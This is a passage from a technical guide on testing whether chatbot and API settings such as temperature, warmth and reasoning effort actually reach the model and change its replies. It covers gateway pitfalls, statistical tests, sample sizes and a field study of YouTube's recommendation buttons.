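In one example, the specially trained model made a news story less formal by adding phrases such as "totally getting roasted". The average sentence grew from 23 words to 33, which raised the formula's grade level by 3.9. Slightly shorter words lowered it by 1.2, so the text was rated 2.7 grades harder, though many readers would probably disagree. When the researchers asked a small language model to compare originals with rewrites, its judgments matched the formulas on 73% of comparisons for difficulty and formality, 67% for vocabulary and 84% for length, where guessing would give 50%. Either the small model or the formulas must often be wrong. The mismatch on length may arise partly because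 the small model was asked which version was "more verbose", and a long text need not be verbose.

The same arithmetic works for a setting if the reply at the default value serves as the starting point. A label such as "more warm" gives no target distance, so a tester cannot calculate miscalibration without inventing one. The tester can still calculate orthogonality, which requires only the direction given by the label. But that result is meaningful only if the control changes replies by more than chance does. Even two replies at the same setting differ in length and difficulty, so a control that does nothing would seem to have large side effects.

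### Scoring benefits against side effects

Some side effects matter more than others. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) recommends checking for side effects on general abilities and on qualities closely related to the one being changed. For example, a setting meant to stop a model from refusing harmless requests should not stop it from refusing dangerous ones.

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put such checks into SteerScope, a set of tests that compares research methods for steering models. It does not test consumer settings. Most of the 23 methods are forms of activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model while it produces a reply. They applied the methods to two small models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and compared the results with asking for the desired quality in a prompt.

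SteerScope scores efficacy, or how well a method produces the intended change, from 0 to 2. A model judge gives 0 if the requested concept is absent from the reply and 2 if it is clearly present. Eleven other measures cover side effects, including fluency, relevance to the question, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and wrongly refused requests. For each one, the researchers subtract the steered model's score from the original model's and divide by the width of the scale, reversing the sign where a lower score is better. The composite is the average of the eleven results, so 0.10 means that the model got worse by an average of 10% of the scale's width.

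They plot efficacy against this composite at each steering strength, so a method cannot look good just because someone chose a favorable one. Stronger steering generally caused larger side effects. One of the most effective methods raised efficacy by 1.30 points on the larger model, with a composite side effect of 0.12. No activation-steering method was more effective than the prompt without causing more side effects. This held under nearly all of a million random weightings of the eleven measures, but less often when a few measures had most of the weight.

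The efficacy scores depend on a judge that agreed modestly with people. In an earlier test, the same kind of judge rated whether a concept was present, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.58. Human raters agreed with each other about as much, with a correlation of 0.57.

An average can hide a large decline on one measure. If a setting cut a model's mathematics score from 100% to 50% and changed nothing else, the composite would be only about 0.05. SteerScope also lets an improvement on one measure cancel a decline on another, whereas Chang and colleagues count any unrequested change as an error. The right rule depends on the promise. OpenAI says that the Less setting for warmth keeps replies the same length, so either longer or shorter replies would break that promise. It also promises to keep ChatGPT's capabilities the same, but few users would complain if a colder ChatGPT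 were better at mathematics.

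## Checking that the setting reaches the model

Before measuring replies, a tester should run a manipulation check, which is a test that the setting changed the thing it acts on directly. If a program discards the setting before it reaches the model, an experiment will find no effect, but that result will not show how the model responds to the setting.

### From the menu to the model

A setting can pass through up to six stages. Outside software reaches the model through the provider's API (application programming interface), which accepts requests and returns replies.

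| Stage | How the setting can get lost | What a tester can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | The menu shows a new value but doesn't save it | The menu after reloading the page |
| Application | It leaves the value out or sends its own default | The outgoing request |
| Gateway | It drops the value or translates it into another | Its documentation and logs, and the same request sent without it |
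| Provider's API | It rejects the value, or accepts and ignores it | Error messages, and any settings repeated in the response |
| Router | It passes the request to another model or company | The model and company named in the response |
| Model | It gets the value but behaves the same | Token counts and the replies themselves |

The best first check is to compare the outgoing requests at different settings. If a developer logs the requests to the model with a slider at 1 and at 10 and they are identical, the slider is probably disconnected, and the developer doesn't need a statistical test to show this. Users of a web application can use their browser's developer tools to read the requests it sends to the operator's server, but not those the server sends to the model. Identical requests are weaker evidence here, because the operator may store the user's choice in an account and add it later.

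When a request leaves out a setting, a gateway or application may fill in a default. The gateway OpenRouter uses a temperature of 1.0 if the request doesn't include one, according to OpenRouter's *Parameters*. When Anthropic added Claude Opus 4.7 to its coding application, Claude Code, it made xhigh the default effort level and moved existing users who had never chosen a level to xhigh, according to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*. A tester should therefore send an explicit value on both sides of a comparison.

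Some APIs repeat the settings in their response, which shows that the API received them but not that it applied them. Token counts are better evidence for reasoning effort, because more reasoning produces more tokens, and the provider usually reports and bills them. If low and high effort use the same number of tokens over many difficult requests, the setting is probably not reaching the model. This check doesn't work for temperature, which has no similar effect on token counts.

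### Errors and silent acceptance

Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature or two other sampling settings, top_p and top_k, which limit the tokens the model can choose from. A developer who sends Anthropic's API a non-default value for any of them gets error 400 (invalid request), according to a user's summary of Anthropic's migration guide in *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* OpenRouter silently ignores all three settings for the same model: "your request will still succeed, but the parameters will have no effect." The gateway presumably removes them before forwarding the request, since Anthropic would otherwise reject it.

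Errors are inconvenient, but they prompt developers to fix faults. Users of the coding application Cursor found that Opus 4.7 failed on Amazon's Bedrock service, and a staff member replied in *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400* that Cursor was still sending a temperature setting. If Bedrock had ignored the setting, Cursor could have kept sending it for months without anyone noticing.

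The most useful error messages also include an alternative. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists the message developers get if they try to turn off thinking, which this model doesn't allow. The message directs them to the effort setting. On Claude Opus 5, turning thinking off at the xhigh or max effort level returns an error, according to Anthropic's *migration guide*, so neither setting can override the other without the developer knowing.

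Researchers have had settings silently ignored in their own experiments. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave language models a graduate economics exam, set the temperature to 0 on every request to make the answers as repeatable as possible. OpenAI's API rejects that setting for its reasoning models, but the gateway that handled the requests accepted it, and those models ran at their default temperature. *PerfArena* (2026), which compared AI-written code, requested a temperature of 0 from four models. Two applied it, and the other two, from Google and DeepSeek, ignored it.

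*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) counts 33 models without a temperature control in a catalogue of 205. OpenAI's 27 reject the parameter, and Google's one ignores it. Anthropic's five reject it or, according to Anthropic's documentation, ignore it, so Anthropic's API may also sometimes return no error.

Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter silently ignored its own "reasoning.effort" field on Claude 4.6 and newer models. Anyone who used that field in May to compare low effort with high on these models was testing the same effort level twice. The "verbosity" field did set the effort level during that time, and it still takes precedence if a request contains both fields.

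The field now works, but some of its values are duplicates. OpenRouter changes "minimal" to "low" for Opus 4.7, and "xhigh" to "high" for Claude models that have no xhigh level. A tester who finds no difference between two of these labels may therefore have sent the model the same setting twice.

### Two opposite remedies

LiteLLM's *Drop Unsupported Params* describes how this gateway software handles settings that a model doesn't support. By default, LiteLLM stops with an error if a developer sends one. If the developer turns on "drop_params", LiteLLM removes the setting and sends the rest of the request.

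Several companies may run the same open model, and OpenRouter passes a developer's request to one of them. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* explains that companies can receive a request even if they don't support one of its settings, and they then ignore that setting. If the developer turns on "require_parameters", OpenRouter sends the request only to companies that support every setting in it.

For a test, LiteLLM's option, drop_params, should be off and OpenRouter's option should be on. The tester may not know whether drop_params is on, because a business can turn it on for everyone who uses its LiteLLM server. LiteLLM also has a function that returns its own list of supported settings for a given model.

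Both remedies rely on correct information about what each company supports, and that information may be wrong. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) checked 36 services that run two open models and are available through OpenRouter. Each service received 20 prompts at temperatures of 0 and 1, and the first 16 tokens of the replies were compared. Six services appeared to ignore the temperature. With only 20 prompts, the check could have missed a real effect, especially if the model nearly always begins its reply in the same way. That is less likely for five of the six, which ran Gemma 4 31B, because ten other services running that model passed.

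### Which model answered

A router is software that decides where each request goes. For every request, OpenRouter picks among the companies that offer the chosen model, partly at random and partly by price, speed and reliability. If the request to one company fails, OpenRouter tries another unless the developer has turned this off.

The company that serves a model can affect its replies. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared companies that offered the same open model through OpenRouter, and could distinguish the companies in 14 of 15 pairs using only the text of the replies. They attribute the differences to the software and to quantization, which means storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory.

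A setting can change which company handles a request. If only some companies support "verbosity", OpenRouter sends requests that contain it only to them. A developer who compares high verbosity with no verbosity setting may therefore also be comparing two companies. To avoid this, the developer can name one company's exact version of the model, turn off fallbacks, and give the setting a value in every request.

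Fallback models cause a similar problem. OpenRouter lets developers list other models to try if the first is unavailable, and Anthropic has an optional feature that sends refused requests to another model. With that feature on, a setting that led to more refusals would also get more of its replies from the substitute model. With it off, a refusal from Claude Opus 5.5 returns the status code for a successful request, so a tester who looks only for errors would count it as an ordinary reply.

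The model name in the response helps catch these substitutions, but it is only as reliable as the company that sends it. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of unofficial resellers in which a service sold as GPT-5 produced text that matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

Users of consumer apps have less evidence of whether their setting took effect. In *Model selection not being honored*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, people complained that they had selected ChatGPT's Thinking model but got instant replies to requests for translations and grammar fixes. They suspected that a weaker model was answering, and nobody from OpenAI confirmed or denied it in the thread. Speed alone doesn't show which model answered, because a thinking model may also spend very little time on an easy request.

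### The app and the API

Researchers usually test models through the API because it is easier to automate, while most people use an app. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) checked whether the two give the same results. They asked GPT-5.3 Instant 401 multiple-choice questions from SafetyBench and from BBQ, which covers social bias. In both ChatGPT and OpenAI's API, they asked each question three times with web search and three times without it, collecting 4,812 replies.

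| Correct answers | API | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, search off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ, search on | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench, search off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench, search on | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Web search, which is itself a setting, lowered accuracy on SafetyBench by 7.9 percentage points in the API but by only 1.5 in ChatGPT. A tester who assumed the API result also held in ChatGPT would have overestimated the drop about fivefold. The effects of other settings could also differ between the API and the app, although the researchers did not test any.

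ChatGPT and the API disagreed more often than chance variation between replies would explain. On BBQ with search off, two API replies to the same question chose different answers 8.9% of the time, and two ChatGPT replies did so 10% of the time. An API reply and a ChatGPT reply differed 13% of the time. The gap was small but statistically significant over the whole experiment. ChatGPT's own system prompt and moderation may explain the differences, but the researchers did not isolate the cause.

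### Testing for any difference at all

The same comparison, within groups and between them, works for a setting when a tester can see only the replies. The tester does not have to decide in advance what the setting should change. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed the method to find out whether companies were running unaltered versions of Meta's Llama models. They compared each company's replies with replies from a trusted copy. To test a control, the tester compares replies from one system at two settings, A and B:

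1. Choose about 25 prompts that allow many different answers, and collect about ten replies to each prompt at each setting. Alternate between the settings so that any update during the test affects both.
2. Measure the similarity of every pair of replies to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues line up the two texts and count the positions where they have the same token or character.
3. Calculate the distance between the settings from the average similarities.
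4. Shuffle the labels "A" and "B" at random among the replies to each prompt, and calculate the distance again. Repeat this about a thousand times.
5. Count how often the shuffled labels give a distance at least as large as the real one. This proportion is the p-value, and a small one means that chance is an unlikely explanation.

The distance, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

distance = S(A,A) + S(B,B) − 2 × S(A,B)

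S(A,A) is the average similarity between two different replies at setting A, S(B,B) is the corresponding average for B, and S(A,B) is the average similarity between a reply at A and a reply at B. If the setting does nothing, all three averages should be about equal and the distance should be close to zero.

Suppose a tester asks for a colour four times at each of two temperatures. The low temperature gives red, red, red and red, and the high one gives red, blue, green and blue. A pair of replies scores 1 if the words match and 0 if they don't. S(A,A) is then 1, S(B,B) is 1/6 and S(A,B) is 1/4, so the distance is 0.67. There are 70 ways to divide these eight replies into two labelled groups of four, and ten of them give a distance of 0.67. The p-value is therefore 10/70, or 0.14, which is too high to rule out chance. If a second prompt gave the same pattern, the p-value would fall to 0.02.

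Gao and colleagues detected altered models 77.4% of the time in the median case, using 25 prompts and ten replies to each. The alterations included quantization and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. When they applied the test to 31 commercial services in the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 as different from Meta's original models. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

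More sensitive tests exist, but they need more access. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes one that detected changes in temperature and top_p more reliably than the distance test. It requires a copy of the model on the tester's own computer, so it doesn't work for closed models such as GPT-6 or Claude. *DiFR* (2025) recommends that the tester and the company share a sampling seed, a number that fixes the random draws. The correct output is then almost fully determined, so even small deviations are easy to detect.

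A significant difference between two groups of replies shows that the setting reached the model only if nothing else differed between the groups, which is hard to ensure. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that replies from two copies of the same model can differ quite a lot because the copies run on different software. A tester can check for such problems with an A/A test, which compares two groups of replies collected under the same setting. If A/A tests often find a significant difference, something other than the setting is affecting the results. The tester needs a separate experiment to find out whether the setting made the promised change.

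### When the test finds nothing

A null result (no significant difference) is harder to interpret, because a working setting may have an effect too small for the test to detect, or no effect on the prompts tested. A null result is stronger evidence that the setting isn't reaching the model if the test was likely to detect a working setting.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well different settings can be detected from a model's text. They asked models for random numbers and strings, which reveal a lot about how the software draws tokens, and trained a classifier to distinguish the settings using eight replies at a time.

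| Settings compared | Classifier's score (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Temperature 0 and any higher temperature | About 0.99 |
| Neighbouring temperatures above 0 | About 0.58 |
| Temperatures 1.5 and 2.0 | About 0.5 |
| Minimal and high reasoning effort | 0.92 |

At temperature 0, one model gave the same string of 16 random bits 80 times in a row. If a tester requests random bits at temperatures of 0 and 1 and the outputs are equally varied, the temperature setting is almost certainly not reaching the model. Finding no difference between 1.5 and 2.0 is very weak evidence of this, because the test would probably miss the difference even if the setting worked.

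Tests can also miss a setting that works only some of the time. Mei and colleagues simulated a company that secretly answered 10% of requests with a different model. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test never detected this with 200 requests, partly because the researchers had set it to tolerate ordinary differences between companies. A gateway that passed on a setting in only 10% of requests could be just as hard to detect.

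A tester who finds no difference can learn more by repeating the test where the setting should work. For example, suppose that replies at temperatures of 0 and 1 show no difference when the requests go through a gateway, but differ clearly when the tester sends the same number of requests straight to the company that runs the model. The test was sensitive enough to detect a difference, so the gateway is the likely cause of the null result. If neither route shows a difference, the result remains ambiguous.

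## Designing the experiment and judging its result

Once a tester knows what a control should do and has checked that it reaches the model, an experiment can measure its effect.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Jerry Kaplan, 2026) describes a careful procedure for such an experiment. Kaplan wanted to know whether techniques that make a model cheaper to run also make its replies worse, but most of the procedure also applies to changes in the system prompt or other settings.

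### The procedure

1. Write down the prediction, including the measure, the smallest change that would count as success, the number of replies, and the rules for excluding any of them.
2. Choose prompts on which the promised change could happen, and send every prompt at every setting.
3. Run the requests in random order, so that the settings alternate throughout the test.
4. Start a new session for each request, with saved memories turned off.
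5. Remove anything that identifies the setting before a person or a model judges the replies.
6. Test every level, not only the lowest and the highest.

A written prediction stops the tester from choosing, after the fact, whichever measure happened to change. It also exposes mistakes. Kaplan recorded a prediction for every technique before generating any text. Kaplan expected two of the techniques to lower quality by 0.59 and 1.05 points on a seven-point scale, but they lowered it by 1.07 and 1.67, partly because the new test included harder problems.

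The prompts need to leave room for the model's answers to improve. In Kaplan's test, the unmodified model got the top rating on every arithmetic problem, so the judge could only have detected a decline. A "think harder" setting would look useless on those problems even if it worked.

Random order matters because a model's performance can change during the week. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours for almost three months. The average score followed daily and weekly patterns, with a gap of about 14% of the full scale between the highest and lowest points. A tester who ran one setting on Monday morning and the other on Saturday night could mistake this for an effect of the setting. The study covered only one task and one model, so the pattern may be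 weaker elsewhere, but alternating the settings takes no extra effort.

Small differences in the prompt can also change a chatbot's answers. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5 twice a day for 30 days, in a fresh temporary chat each time. The order of the actions changed each day but stayed the same for both runs within a day. Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day, and Vasilyev thinks the new order was the most likely reason.

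Kaplan's judge, a language model, saw only the prompt and the reply. If judges compare replies in pairs, the tester should also randomise which setting's reply comes first. Asking judges to guess the setting is of limited use as a check, because a working warmth control will make the warmer reply easy to identify.

Testing every level matters because an effect may not grow steadily. In a later paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained copies of a small model on medical advice, with a different share of subtly harmful answers in each copy. When the models reasoned before answering, self-interested behaviour hardly changed until the harmful share reached 90%, when it rose by about 9 percentage points. Testing only 0% and 75% would have missed this effect, while testing only 0% and 100% would have found a 12-point change and suggested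 that it was gradual. A slider with five positions could likewise have no effect until the last one.

### Checking the experiment itself

An A/A test gives both groups the same setting, so it should find no more statistically significant differences than chance would produce. In Kaplan's drift study, 40 model versions answered three sets of questions twice each. Of the 120 comparisons between the first and second answers, three were significant, fewer than the six or so expected by chance. Kaplan also found that readings of the same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so small differences between runs on separate servers meant little.

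An A/A test also gives the tester a baseline for judging the size of an effect. Two of Vasilyev's configurations were Claude Opus 5 at high and at max effort. Their scores differed by 0.38 points on average, about as much as two same-day runs at either level. This doesn't mean the effort setting failed, because nobody claimed that more effort would change Claude's view of presidents.

A positive control is a change that the experiment should detect. The easiest one is to ask in the prompt for the change that the setting is supposed to make. If adding "please be warmer" to the prompt raises the warmth ratings but the warmth setting does not, the experiment can detect warmth and the problem is the setting. If neither raises them, the measure or the prompts may be unsuitable.

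The positive control should be about as strong as the effect the tester is looking for. An instruction to write like an adoring grandmother would raise the ratings even if the judge were too crude to notice a modest increase in warmth.

### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

In 2022, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published a large field experiment with several of these features. It tested the buttons that YouTube offers for avoiding unwanted video recommendations. Volunteers installed a browser extension, and Mozilla randomly assigned them to six groups. For five of the groups, the extension added an identical "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. In four of these, the button sent YouTube a different signal for each group: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Remove from watch history". In the fifth, a placebo group, it sent nothing. The sixth group had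 no button.

Mozilla's *Quantitative study* reports that 6,147 of 22,722 volunteers rejected at least one video. The researchers paired each rejected video with the videos that YouTube recommended afterwards, and called a recommendation bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. Research assistants labelled 44,434 pairs. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports that, among these pairs, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, "Remove from watch history" 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

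The placebo group was essential. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports that bad recommendations became rarer over time regardless of the button, perhaps because YouTube gradually gives less weight to old interests. Comparing each person's feed before and after they pressed the button would have made this decline look like an effect of the button.

YouTube objected to Mozilla's test, saying that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because filtering them could create echo chambers, 9to5Google reported. A spokeswoman said viewers can block a particular video or channel, according to The Hill's *Dislike button has little impact on YouTube recommendations*. On this view, Mozilla tested for something YouTube had never promised. One of Mozilla's volunteers removed a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough and then got one about a father who ate silica gel. Mozilla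 counted the second video as a failure, but YouTube could say it was a different video.

The objection is reasonable for "Dislike", a label that implies very little. It is less convincing for "Don't recommend channel", which Mozilla could also test by YouTube's own standard. About 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video in the placebo group, compared with about 0.1% with the button. The button therefore prevented most of these recommendations, but not all. Some of the rest may have appeared because volunteers went back to watch the channel, although Mozilla doubts that this explains every case.

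### Why automated accounts found larger effects

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested the same buttons with automated accounts. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as atheism or right-wing politics, and then made 40 attempts to remove the topic, all by the same method. The researchers counted how many of the top ten recommendations came from channels on that topic.

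| Button | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

"Not interested" did worst in Mozilla's study and best in Liu and colleagues' study, partly because the two studies differed in what they counted as unwanted and where they counted it. Mozilla counted similar videos on both the homepage and the sidebar beside the playing video. Liu and colleagues' 88% fall applies only to the homepage, and they found no significant effect in the sidebar. Adding their homepage and sidebar counts gives a fall of about 41%. That is still far from Mozilla's result, and Mozilla found only a slight difference between the homepage and the sidebar.

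The result probably also depends on how the experiment defines a similar video. Two of the three examples in Mozilla's report pair a rejected video with another from the same channel, a recommendation that blocking the channel would prevent. Liu and colleagues counted every channel on a topic. After their accounts used "Don't recommend channel", the blocked channels almost disappeared, but other channels on the same topic remained.

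The automated accounts also used the buttons differently from people. Mozilla's volunteers rejected about five videos each, on any subject, and kept watching whatever they liked. An automated account that deleted its most recent video 40 times could erase everything it had watched on the topic, which helps explain why this worked well. Mozilla's figures are a better guide to what happens when ordinary people press a button occasionally, while Liu and colleagues' figures are a better guide to what a determined user can achieve.

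A TikTok study supports the second conclusion. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Levi Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) copied one account's viewing history to other accounts and ran an A/A test to check that the copies received similar shares of cooking videos. In a later test, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it and 4.75% for accounts that marked every cooking video "Not interested". When accounts stopped using the button and watched the topic again, the topic sometimes returned. A test that ended after the first 200 videos would not have shown this.

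### How many replies a test needs

Suppose an operator turns on a setting that should make a model refuse fewer harmless requests, and the tester wants to detect a fall in refusals from 20% to 10%. By convention, the test should have 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the setting does nothing. The number of independent replies needed at each setting is

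n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.2, p₂ is 0.1 and p̄ is their average, 0.15. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. This gives about 199 replies per setting. Smaller effects need far more, such as about 906 per setting to detect a fall from 20% to 15%.

To show that a setting does not matter, the tester needs an equivalence test. The tester first chooses a margin, such as 5 percentage points, and then tests whether the effect is smaller than that in both directions. The setting passes if the whole 90% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, lies between −5 and +5. If the refusal rate is really 20% at both settings, the number of replies needed for an 80% chance of passing is

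n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² ≈ 1,097

The first test, with 199 replies per setting, was too small to show this. Even if the observed rate had been exactly 20% at both settings, the 90% interval for the difference would have run from −6.6 to +6.6 points.

### Many replies to a few prompts

These numbers assume that every reply is independent, as if each one answered a different prompt chosen at random. But most tests collect several replies to each prompt, and these resemble one another because a model refuses some requests nearly every time and others almost never.

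Suppose the tester collects 20 replies to each of 50 prompts, and the correlation between replies to the same prompt is 0.3. The loss of information is given by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.3 = 6.7

The 1,000 replies at each setting then carry only as much information as about 149 independent ones (1,000 / 6.7), which is too few even to detect the fall from 20% to 10% reliably. Treating the replies as independent makes results look much more certain than they are. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the correct margin of error was three times the usual one on a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Similarly, the 163 million video pairs that Mozilla analysed came from at most 6,147 people, so they carry less information than the same number of independent pairs would.

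The tester can recover part of the loss by using the same prompts at both settings and comparing the results prompt by prompt. To do this, the tester calculates each prompt's refusal rate at each setting, subtracts one rate from the other, and analyses the 50 differences. A prompt that the model nearly always refuses then adds little noise, because its refusal rate is high at both settings.

How much this helps depends on r, the correlation between the prompts' underlying refusal rates at the two settings. With a refusal rate near 20%, the variance of a single reply is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Of this, 30% (0.048) comes from differences between prompts and 70% (0.112) from differences between replies to the same prompt. The variance of the estimated effect is

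2 × [0.048 × (1 − r) / 50 + 0.112 / 1,000]

| | Standard error (points) | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power (points) | Independent replies with the same information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts at each setting | 4.6 | 13.0 | 149 |
| Same prompts, r = 0.5 | 3.4 | 9.6 | 270 |
| Same prompts, r = 0.8 | 2.5 | 6.9 | 526 |

Using more prompts helps further. With five replies to each of 200 prompts and r = 0.8, the same 1,000 replies carry as much information as 1,000 independent ones, and the test can detect an effect of 5 points.

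The gains are similar on real tests. Wang (2025) calculates in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that two typical models must differ by 11 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

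A better judge usually helps less. In Kaplan's first study, the judge's inconsistency accounted for only 8% of the variance, and most of the rest came from the model. Miller advises against reducing the noise by setting the temperature to 0, because this changes the behaviour under test and may not help. For example, if a model answers one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, at temperature 0 it may always get the first right and the second wrong. This makes the differences between questions larger, and repeating the questions cannot reduce them.

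### What "not significant" means

Suppose a tester collects only 50 independent replies at each setting and finds ten refusals at one and five at the other. The difference is not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the setting has no effect, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a 4-point rise in refusals to a 24-point fall. If changing the setting halved the refusal rate from 20% to 10%, a test of this size would detect the change less than a third of the time.

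In Mozilla's audit, volunteers who saw the "Stop Recommending" button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 times for those without it. The difference was not statistically significant, because a few people gave enormous amounts of feedback. After the researchers excluded everyone with more than 50 submissions, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was significant. An exclusion like this is more convincing if the researchers chose it before seeing the data, but the first result was not evidence that the button had no effect.

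The opposite mistake is to treat every statistically significant effect as important. On one of Kaplan's two models, a technique that should not have changed the replies lowered their quality by 0.14 points, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.27. The difference was significant but well below the 0.3 points that Kaplan had chosen as the smallest difference of practical interest.

### Testing many settings at once

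If a tester checks 20 settings that do nothing, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to work. The same happens with five settings checked on four measures each. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, each p-value must be below 0.0025, and detecting the fall from 20% to 10% takes about 380 replies per setting instead of 199. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that applies such corrections and also handles paired and clustered data.

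Another remedy is to explore first and then test the most promising result on new prompts. Kaplan's drift study first tested seven kinds of behaviour, then retested the two that had changed most clearly, using new questions. The change in self-interested behaviour fell from about 18 points in the first run to 12 in the second. Some shrinkage is normal, because chance often inflates the results that stand out in a first test.

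### Five verdicts

Kaplan sorts results into "equivalent", "worse" and "undetermined". Tests of an advertised control need more categories, because a control can work but do less than advertised. In the invented examples below, the provider promises at least 10 percentage points fewer refusals of harmless requests, and the tester treats a reduction of less than 5 points as negligible.

| Verdict | When it applies | Example: 90% interval for the fall in refusals |
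|---|---|---|
| Works as promised | The change is at least as large as promised, and nothing changes that should stay the same | 12 to 18 points |
| Works partly | The change is in the right direction but too small, or happens only at some levels or in some contexts | 6 to 9 points |
| Works with side effects | The promised change happens, but so does a change in something that should stay the same | 12 to 18 points, but replies are 40% longer |
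| No effect above a stated size | The whole interval lies within the margin | −2 to 3 points |
| Undecided | The interval is too wide to choose between the other verdicts, or the experiment failed one of its own checks | −3 to 14 points |

The fourth verdict must state the size of effect it rules out, as in "no effect above 5 points", because no experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero. It also requires a successful positive control. The first verdict requires equivalence tests on the qualities that should stay the same, because a non-significant change in reply length, for example, does not show that the length stayed the same.

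A control can receive two verdicts if it partly works and also has side effects. If it reliably changes behaviour in the wrong direction, none of the five verdicts fits, and the tester should report that change instead.

By these definitions, YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" button partly works, even if YouTube is promising only to stop recommending that channel. The verdict on "Not interested" depends on whether the button is supposed to remove one video or a whole topic.

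Results can also differ between contexts. When Kaplan stored a model's numbers at very low precision, quality fell by 0.70 points on average, but by 0.09 on simple arithmetic and 1.11 on harder problems. An overall average would mislead someone who used the model for either purpose. The tester should report each context separately, although each result is then based on fewer prompts and is more likely to be inconclusive.

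### Testing again

A verdict applies only to the version tested, so the tester should rerun a fixed set of prompts on a schedule and after every announced update. The schedule is necessary because providers do not announce every change. During Vasilyev's 30 days, three services changed in ways that shifted the scores but showed little or no sign of the change in the interface. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January, and its scores changed on exactly those days.

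Changes can also affect an app but not the API. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tested how far chatbots endorse a pseudo-scientific text. Grok 4's average score on the web rose from 33 to 71 within two weeks, with no documented change of version, while its score through the API stayed at 25. The API can change too. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that two OpenAI models behaved very differently through the API in early October than in mid-August. Retests should therefore access the system the same way, through the app or the API, as the people who rely on the control.

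Each retest should include every level of the setting. If an update makes all of a chatbot's replies warmer, a tester who reruns only the "More" level may conclude that the control has become stronger, even though the difference between "More" and "Less" hasn't changed.

A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate will produce two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes, so the tester should repeat a surprising result before reporting it. The tester should also save the old replies. If a model judges the replies, an update to that model can look like a change in the product. The tester can check for this by having the updated model rate the old replies again.

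## Testing reasoning-effort and thinking-time settings

An effort setting is supposed to change how much a model reasons, and people pay for the extra reasoning because they expect better answers. A test therefore needs to measure both the amount of reasoning and the quality of the answers. Researchers who measured these have found anything from almost no change in the reasoning to a gain of 40 percentage points in accuracy.

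### What an effort setting can do inside

The simplest effort setting is a limit on reasoning tokens. According to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese model Qwen3 has one, and the software interrupts the reasoning when the model reaches it. Raising the limit from 10,000 tokens to 30,000 has no effect on a problem that takes the model only 500 tokens.

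Effort can also be an instruction that the model has learned to follow. OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models to respond to effort keywords in the system prompt. DeepSeek uses a number from 1 to 100 instead, as it explains in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its report on the model of that name. During training, DeepSeek reduced the model's reward for every reasoning token, and reduced it less when the number was high:

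penalty = min{C, k(b) × ℓ / L}, where k(b) = k₀ × e^(−(b − b_min) / τ)

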